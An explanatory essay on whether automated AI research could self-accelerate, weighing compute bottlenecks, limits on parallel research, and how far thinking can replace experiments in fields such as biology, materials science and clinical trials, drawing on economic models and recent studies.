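Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because the laboratories were also adding staff and chips. Showing that would require measuring how much progress speeds up when those inputs stay the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't do this. In one of them, AI went from reproducing about 20% of a set of published research results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later, but that doesn't measure how much faster AI development became. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide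 their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which laboratories would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments, and automation directly adds only thinking. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort no matter how many automated researchers there are.

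Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this time. The more the laboratories responded by shifting from researchers to computing power, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would let plentiful thinking make up for scarce chips.

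But an idea that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages, even though computation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

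Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and didn't know how much computing power the laboratories used for research. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. For the second estimate, as they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the answer.

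Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. AI researchers could then learn more using the same chips.

Even an elasticity below 1 could allow a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an example that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83. With today's computing power and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, software would improve about 30 times as fast as it does now. That pace couldn't last on a fixed stock of chips, because advances would keep getting harder while research effort could no longer grow. But AI could change a great deal before progress slowed.

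### Loops through chips and money

More capable AI could also help supply the missing chips, by designing better ones or earning the money to buy them. With these routes included, the strength of the loop through AI research no longer has to exceed 1 by itself. It is about 0.56 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. By their formula, the total would reach 1 if each point of capability also raised the money available for training computation by about 7%.

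A 7% rise in the whole economy's output from such a small step would be far beyond anything seen so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. A 7% rise is more plausible for an AI company's own budget, since the leading companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year. But most of that budget comes from investors, who provide it because of what they expect AI to do later and could change their minds.

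*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole network of research fields, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other fields produced a singularity within six years. The automation in other fields matters because it lets progress in software spread to them, and they then supply software research with better or more plentiful hardware.

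The result depends on software research being fully automated, which it isn't yet. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks resistant to automation don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet in an economy with many slow tasks, and the simulation doesn't show that the world will meet it.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough probabilities that each loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are its researchers' judgements, not measurements. If they are right, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because a new model can be used almost immediately, whereas chip factories take years to build.

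### Faster AI research without faster medicine

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback condition requires only narrow capabilities, so AI research could keep accelerating even if AI's ability to choose a drug target or plan a clinical trial improved no faster than before.

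Automated research could easily keep speeding itself up because a computer can often check quickly whether a new algorithm works. Computers can also quickly check much programming and mathematics, so AI can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from the results. Biology offers fewer such opportunities. Chan and colleagues expect progress there to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

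Unequal progress can also stop the loop within AI research. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have a limit to how far they can improve. For example, software that already gets 50% of the theoretical maximum out of a chip can't improve more than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a time, then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

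Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that tries to raise its test scores and in doing so discovers how to learn from far fewer examples. That would help most in fields where data are scarce, including much of medicine.

How much the distinction matters also depends on what AI can already do when the acceleration begins. Ord points out that in many of these models, AI becomes cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so they predict a "labour explosion". Cheaper AI would do little for medicine if it couldn't do medical research. But once AI can do nearly all the thinking that medical research needs, lower running costs would multiply the number of AI medical researchers as readily as the number of AI programmers. A narrow acceleration that began earlier could leave software years ahead of medicine.

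## How much research can be done at the same time?

If AI gets cheaper to run, the number of artificial researchers could grow enormously. But extra researchers speed up discovery only if they have something different to do. The idea production function assumes that they always do, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up growth by the same proportion whether the number rises from ten thousand to twenty thousand or from ten billion to twenty billion. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that a field can use only so many researchers at once.

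A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everybody can already use the first team's result. So more researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do the tasks at the same time and combine the results.

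Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the whole factory quickly. The ceiling therefore depends on the tools that engineers have at the time.

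### Work that has to be done in sequence

The ceiling exists partly because some steps need the result of the step before. When a developer trains a language model, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers thousands of times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips can share the arithmetic within a step or train other models at the same time, but they can't do step 1,000 before step 999. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems consist of dependent steps like these. Getting through such a sequence sooner would require faster chips rather than more of them.

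Researchers also have to choose experiments sequentially, using early results to decide what to try next. They could avoid this only by trying every possibility at once, which is impossible in practice. In Trammell's example, a model with ten trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

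AIs doing research could get through a sequence of research steps faster by thinking faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports this with a thought experiment about an AI company that has fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a great many fast AI researchers to make much more. The comparison is persuasive for thinking, but experiments also take time to run, which human researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* listed as a possible bottleneck.

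If each round of AI improvement has a minimum length, an explosion eventually turns into steady exponential growth. Ord finds this mechanism particularly likely. He writes that progress would be steady while people do the research, accelerate as AI takes over, and then settle at a constant rate that depends on the speed of the machines. Later, it may reach a limit on how good AI can get.

That constant rate could still be extremely high. If each generation of AI is twice as good as the last and takes at least three months to produce, AI can improve up to 16-fold a year, or about 4,000-fold if the minimum is one month.

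### Coordinating a million researchers

The ceiling also depends on how well researchers coordinate. A million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and fit their work together. Trammell calls whatever makes this easier "parallelization technology", and cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

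AI researchers would have big advantages over people in working in parallel. A new copy can start with the same knowledge as the others, without years of education, and copies can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but points out that this would raise the ceiling on that number without removing it. If the jump raised the ceiling a thousandfold, research effort that started at the old ceiling and grew fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, would reach the new one in a little over four years.

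Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Copies of today's AI models are much less varied than a human team. He expects developers will eventually be able to make them more varied, because they can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a brain.

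AI might also get around the coordination problem by becoming more capable instead of more numerous. Each AI researcher could get better at choosing which problems to work on. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Trammell suggested that a company could have a single integrated mind several times larger, instead of several employees who each understand only part of a project. This seems to be the strongest reply to the coordination problem, because a single mind doesn't have to divide the work and explain it to others. More capable researchers would help less with work that has to be done in sequence, though they might need fewer rounds of experiments.

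Researchers with nothing useful to do on one problem can move to another. Work on one disease rarely has to wait for work on a different one, so a huge AI workforce could advance thousands of neglected subjects at once. The limit on parallel research matters more for a single technology that needs many advances made in sequence, such as successive generations of AI.

### When the ceiling sets the pace

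In Trammell's model, a field's effective research effort is its total research effort or its parallel capacity, whichever is smaller. Parallel capacity is the amount of effort that parallelization technology allows the field to use at once. If a field has ten million researchers but can use only one million at once, it progresses as if it had one million. Raising the capacity also takes research, which is subject to the same limits.

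What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast this capacity grows:

- If capacity grows at least as fast as raw effort, the ceiling never matters and the usual condition for an explosion applies (returns to research effort above 1).
- If capacity grows more slowly than raw effort but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If capacity grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

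The idea production function gives rough numbers for these cases. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that each 1% rise in efficiency raises parallel capacity by *p*%. Once capacity is the scarcer quantity, effective effort grows in proportion to A^p, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(pλ − β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if *p* is greater than β/λ. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to AI research (λ/β) were 1.2 to 1.9, so the threshold for *p* is between about 0.53 and 0.83.

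The table uses λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, which gives returns of 1.33. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed, that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that research effort is at the ceiling from the start.

| Rise in capacity for each 1% rise in efficiency | Tenth doubling of efficiency | All ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 2.0 months | 3.4 years | Usual explosion |
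| 0.875% | 3.9 months | 4.6 years | Slower explosion |
| 0.75% | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | Steady growth |
| 0.5% | 28 months | 13.7 years | Growth slows |

Steady growth takes less than twice as long as the usual explosion to reach the first thousandfold improvement. The gap widens after that, so the capacity to do research in parallel matters most for how far an acceleration goes.

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and history may be little help in finding it. Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, we can learn little from past growth rates about what happens when researchers are plentiful but the capacity to use them is scarce. If past growth rates imply returns below 1, we can still rule out an explosion, because such returns prevent one in his model too, but returns above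 1 are no longer enough to predict an explosion.

### If each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with the point, describes a different version of the limit. A growing population of AI researchers would take on the tasks that are easiest to divide first. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to divide, until extra researchers had almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. To represent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace the idea production function with

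g_A = θ·ln *S*,

where *S* is research effort and θ is a constant. Each tenfold rise in effort now adds the same number of percentage points to growth.

In this equation, a 1% rise in effort raises the growth rate by (1/ln *S*)%. MacAskill and Moorhouse set this at 0.75% today, to match their usual value of λ, so ln *S* starts at 4/3. If TFP currently grows 1.5% a year, θ is 0.015 ÷ 4/3, or 0.01125. Multiplying effort by ten million adds 16.1 to ln *S*, bringing it to about 17.45. Growth is then 0.01125 × 17.45, or 19.6% a year.

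That is about 13 times today's rate. A century of progress in a decade would require ten times today's rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say the margin is small enough that this is no longer clearly achievable, especially because the equation doesn't account for fishing out (new ideas getting harder to find as the easier ones are discovered).

Their comparison still overstates progress, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade produces about 70 years of progress at the old rate. Including fishing out, with their β of 2.4, reduces this to about 35 years. The standard equation gave about 280 years for the same rise in effort.

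The claim that research effort alone could deliver a century of progress in a decade depends heavily on how much research can be done in parallel. The logarithmic equation probably underestimates progress, because it omits the tools that Trammell expects to raise the ceiling. Even 35 years of progress in ten would be a large acceleration.

### What experiments with AI agents can measure

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and compare how far each group got in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raised that size. He suggests using the problem of making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Programmers already compete on this in a public contest, the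 NanoGPT speedrun.

Crowding is hard to separate from fishing out. A larger group that makes more progress reaches the harder improvements sooner, so its later gains shrink even if its members never duplicate work. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same target would reduce this problem.

SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs in the cloud, reported a comparison of this kind, but it varied the number of simultaneous experiments, not the number of agents. It used Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Autoresearch, an agent edits a program that trains a neural network, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats. One agent with 16 chips took about 8 hours to reach a result that took about 72 hours in a simulation with one experiment at a time. The agent could, for example, test six model sizes in one round instead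 of six rounds.

A ninefold gain from 16 times as many simultaneous experiments corresponds to a λ of about 0.8, close to the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use. But a single comparison can't show whether λ would stay that high with 1,600 chips, and Trammell argues that it would eventually fall. The slower time also comes from a simulation, and SkyPilot has a commercial interest in showing that more chips help.

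Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment on the speedrun, in which two coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They worked on a version of the contest that counts the training steps needed to reach a set level of performance, and one of them cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would have taken one chip 19 months. Running the experiments at the same time saved a great deal of waiting, but the company didn't vary the number of agents, so the results don't show how that number affects progress.

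In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The aim was to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. The estimate doesn't show how much of the work could be done at the same time, because a small team working for a year may cost as much as a large team working for a month.

The paper behind Trammell's article also suggests studying the history of the speedrun. Different teams could have found past improvements at the same time if the improvements work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination. A list of records that METR (2026) published in April seems to include both kinds. One record came from upgrading a standard software library, which a team could have done alongside almost anything else. Another came from lowering a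 limit on the model's outputs from 30 to 15, which made sense only after somebody had introduced the limit. METR classified the records by each idea's depth and origin, so measuring how much they depend on one another would take further work, such as retraining the model without individual improvements.

Even a good result on the speedrun would be hard to apply to other fields. Its experiments are short, its goal is a single number, and agents can copy the whole problem as often as they like. Most research is harder to divide, so an estimate based on the speedrun is more likely to be too high than too low for the number of researchers other fields could use at once.

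## How far can thinking replace experiments?

The speedrun suits AI researchers partly because each experiment takes only minutes. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and a physicist may wait years for a bigger particle accelerator. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2008 essay "Thinkism" that such waits rule out a sudden leap in technology. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that greater intelligence could solve problems by thought alone. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, he wrote, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". His example was immortality, which would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Kelly still hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly, but he denied that discoveries would arrive as soon as AI became smarter than humans.

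Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, agree that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. But they expect better minds to learn more from each experiment, run experiments faster and run more of them at once. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much of the waiting is unavoidable.

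### The arithmetic of waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

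speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

If a fifth of a project's time is unavoidable waiting, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole project about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking makes it at most five times faster. A project can finish ten times sooner only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of its original time.

In mathematics, *w* is close to zero. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) notes that an AI agent can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean for a computer to check. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes the same point about parts of theoretical computer science, where the search and the decisive checks can all run at machine speed. The results so far fit this. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a contest called First Proof, and a Google DeepMind system solved six within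 the week allowed. In a single day that autumn, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open questions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

In materials science, by contrast, the number of tests that laboratories can run limits progress more than the length of each test does. Google reports that its AI tool GNoME found 2.2 million new crystals, while finding a new stable crystal through experiments can take months. A laboratory that could make and test ten of GNoME's crystals a day would need about 600 years to test them all, and a hundred such laboratories would need six years. Thinking helps mainly by picking out the few thousand crystals most worth testing.

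Clinical trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. Each patient in the Phase III trial of rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring, takes part for 52 weeks, and the trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start. If everything except those 52 weeks took no time, approval would come after one year instead of three to four. Faster thinking alone would save much less, because recruiting 320 patients and getting through a regulator's review also take time, and the length of the review is partly a social choice.

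These bounds apply to a single project. A field that runs a thousand year-long trials at once gets a thousand results at the end of the year, if none has to wait for another.

### Ways to need fewer experiments

The formula holds the amount of waiting fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence can reduce it. Sometimes the answer is already in old observations, or a quicker test is just as reliable. A researcher can also run many fast, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. An AI might build tools that speed up testing. For example, it could ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It could also skip the tests by building a device that would work if any one of its ten best guesses were right.

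They also suggest combining many tests into one and doing extra thinking to untangle the results. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate drugs works. A laboratory could test them one after another, or it could number them in binary and mix them into ten pools, one for each digit. Each drug goes into the pools for the digits where its number has a 1. The pattern of pools that work then identifies the drug. Ten tests, run at the same time, replace up to 1,000. But the method fails if the drugs interfere with one another, which is common in living cells.

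Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which astronomers confirmed in 1919 by measuring how the sun bent starlight during an eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory could not. Einstein did deduce a great deal from little data, but his case may be unusual. Dario Amodei points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that today's particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

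The Human Genome Project is closer to ordinary research. Yudkowsky and Soares note that planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The time saved was modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. A project that started with those methods could have been several times faster, though somebody first had to build and test the equipment.

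Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best evidence that computation can replace experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. That is far more than a tenfold gain, but it covers only one step in biology. Laboratory methods can also reveal details that matter for how a drug works, such as other molecules attached to the protein. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, because it learned from structures that laboratories had measured.

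MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in other fields, including materials science and pharmacokinetics (the study of how drugs move through the body), but the necessary data may be hard to get. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, says that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that data to train those models are scarce (reported by Peter Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). *Scaling Science* (2026) argues that scientists' selective publication also limits what models can learn about the conditions under which experiments fail.

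Some systems are hard to simulate even with good data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. More intelligence can't remove this limit, though it may help researchers avoid questions that depend on such forecasts.

Even where simulation fails, thinking can improve the choice of experiments. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. According to Google DeepMind, he picked two drugs and the company's AI agent Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This is weak evidence that AI chooses better than an expert, because the comparison covered only five drugs and was published by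 the company that makes the agent. But if the result holds more widely, the same number of experiments would yield more treatments. One of Co-Scientist's drugs didn't help, so Peltz still needed laboratory tests to find out which ones worked.

Co-Scientist also took two days to suggest how certain drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance, according to Google DeepMind. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade reaching the same explanation, which they had not yet published. Co-Scientist ranked it first of the five explanations it suggested. Having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to learn that it was better than the other four.

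### Amodei's middle position

Amodei rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. He compares research to an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. The question is therefore what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five things:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
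- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anybody to predict well.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He expects all of these limits except the physical laws to weaken over time. For instance, AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

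He forecasts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, with millions of copies running at once.

The forecast rests on Amodei's estimate that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters, and many began as small projects that few people thought promising. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit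 genes.

These examples are good evidence that biology has been short of ideas, but weaker evidence that it has had enough laboratories. Some scientists may make repeated discoveries partly because early success brings them money and equipment. Some of the 25 years were also spent on experiments that showed what CRISPR does in bacteria, and a clever person in 1990 would still have needed to do some of them.

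Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if progress needs a minimum number of rounds of experiments. If each round takes three months, one year allows four rounds, however many researchers there are, and ten years allow forty. AI could run a huge number of experiments in each round.

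Amodei also thinks clinical trials could be much quicker, because they are slow largely when drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year for the whole process would be fast enough for his forecast. But those trials were quick partly because the virus spread so fast that researchers soon saw who caught it. A stronger drug for a slow disease would need fewer patients, but it might still need months of treatment to show its effect.

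Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei expects lifespans to double, but adds in a footnote that even if this happened within the ten years, people might not know it by then. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would give an earlier answer. Researchers would have to show that a change in such a marker predicts a longer life, and the most direct way to do that is to wait and see how long people with that change live.

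Amodei later kept the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Hindustan Times, he said in September 2026 that AI-powered biology was on an "exponential trend". Hall writes in Scientific American that AI has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much as mathematics. Neither observation tests Amodei's forecast, which can't be tested until AI is as capable as he describes. But the slow start in biology suggests that progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in medicine.

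### A model with thought and physical inputs

The arithmetic of waiting gives a limit for one project. For a whole field, the idea production function can include physical inputs as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse do this in a footnote, where research effort is

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3.

*C* is the amount of thinking and *P* the amount of equipment, materials and physical labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. The exponent on *C* is 0.7 because about 70% of American spending on research and development goes on labour. As in the paper's main model, the pace of progress is proportional to *S*^0.75. If physical inputs stay fixed, the pace is therefore proportional to *C*^0.525, and a tenfold speedup takes about 80 times as much thinking. Without physical inputs in the model, it takes about 21.5 times as much.

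This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so there is no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same shares, research effort is

*S* = 1 / (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*).

Even with unlimited thinking, *S* can't rise above 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times today's level, so the pace of progress can't exceed 3.3^0.75, or about 2.5 times today's.

The table gives results for other elasticities, with physical inputs fixed. The results are illustrative, because nobody knows the right values, and they don't account for the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

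| Elasticity | Thinking needed for ten times the pace | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 2.5 times today's |
| 0.7 | impossible | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 330 times today's | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 120 times | 3,400 times |
| 1 | 80 times | no limit |

Progress cannot become ten times faster if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.72. The elasticity matters just as much over a whole decade, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, where thinking grows fivefold a year, the standard equation gave about 280 years of progress in ten. If physical inputs are fixed, the result is about 170 years with an elasticity of 1, and at most 18 years with an elasticity of 0.5.

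To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the growth in research effort they require from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That is about enough if the elasticity is 1. If it is well below 1, no amount of extra thinking is enough, so their result depends on an assumption about the elasticity for which they give no direct evidence. Even in AI research, where economists have data on companies' spending, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity were 2.58 and about zero.

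The 70% that goes on labour overstates thinking's share, because it includes people who run equipment and look after animals, and software can't replace that work without robots. If thinking's true share were 0.5, ten times the pace would take about 460 times as much thinking, even with an elasticity of 1.

But it is too pessimistic to assume that physical inputs stay fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant thinking to make laboratories far more valuable, so people would invest in more of them and move workers into running experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, abundant thinking and about 6.5 times today's physical inputs would be enough for ten times the pace. They also argue that a civilisation with so much thinking available could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best experiments.

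They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be fast even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. That is a fair point, but a century's worth of progress concentrated in mathematics and computer science would do little for people waiting for a cure.

### Are untested ideas already piling up?

If experiments are becoming the main limit on research, scientists who use AI should have more ideas than they can test. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for such a backlog in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

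The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Annelies Gamble's 2026 interview with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did almost a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

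These answers only partly support Kelly's view. Most of the researchers did not report a growing backlog, and most did not name experiments or data as their constraint. Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth testing. If they are poor, a longer list of them would not show that laboratories are delaying discovery.

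Records of how scientists use AI show a similar imbalance. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that data analysis and modelling made up 42% of the Gemini interactions. In OpenAI's figures for June and July 2026, reading and learning accounted for more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT, and forming ideas and hypotheses for only 7%. So the backlogs have grown even though scientists mostly use AI for tasks other than coming up with ideas. AI that could do all the thinking in research would presumably add to them much faster.

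Time spent checking AI's work also reduces the gain. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Researchers in health and the life sciences spent the largest share. Codreanu told Gamble that computer scientists and mathematicians check AI's work by reading code or a proof, but biologists often have to run the experiment.

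About half of the respondents also said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. That would make a shortage of experiments worse, because laboratories would use their limited capacity on small advances. Codreanu thinks AI could help by scoring hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh an unlikely but important result against a probable minor one.

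### Automated laboratories

Robotic laboratories could increase the number of experiments. They can work through the night and test many samples at once, and they could record the failures that scientists tend not to publish. They raise *P* in the model and allow AI to control more of the process directly.

So far, automated laboratories suit only some kinds of research. Zou told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Robots that handle real materials also create safety problems that software doesn't have. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, calls them expensive and early in development. Governments have begun to help pay for them. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has committed $100 million to a national network.

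Automation can increase the number of experiments more than it can shorten each one. A robot can remove the hours a finished sample waits for a technician, but it can't make cells divide or chemicals react faster. If an experiment takes two weeks of preparation and two weeks of cell growth, perfect automation can at most halve its length, although the same building might run a hundred times as many experiments. Automated laboratories should help most where researchers have many independent candidates to test, as with GNoME's crystals, and least where each experiment is long and depends on the result of the previous one.

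### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

Anthropic formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and built it a laboratory. The group's AI agents search DNA data and propose hypotheses, which its scientists test there. In September the company announced an early result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

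The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembled the repeats that first drew biologists' attention to CRISPR. Anthropic said an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

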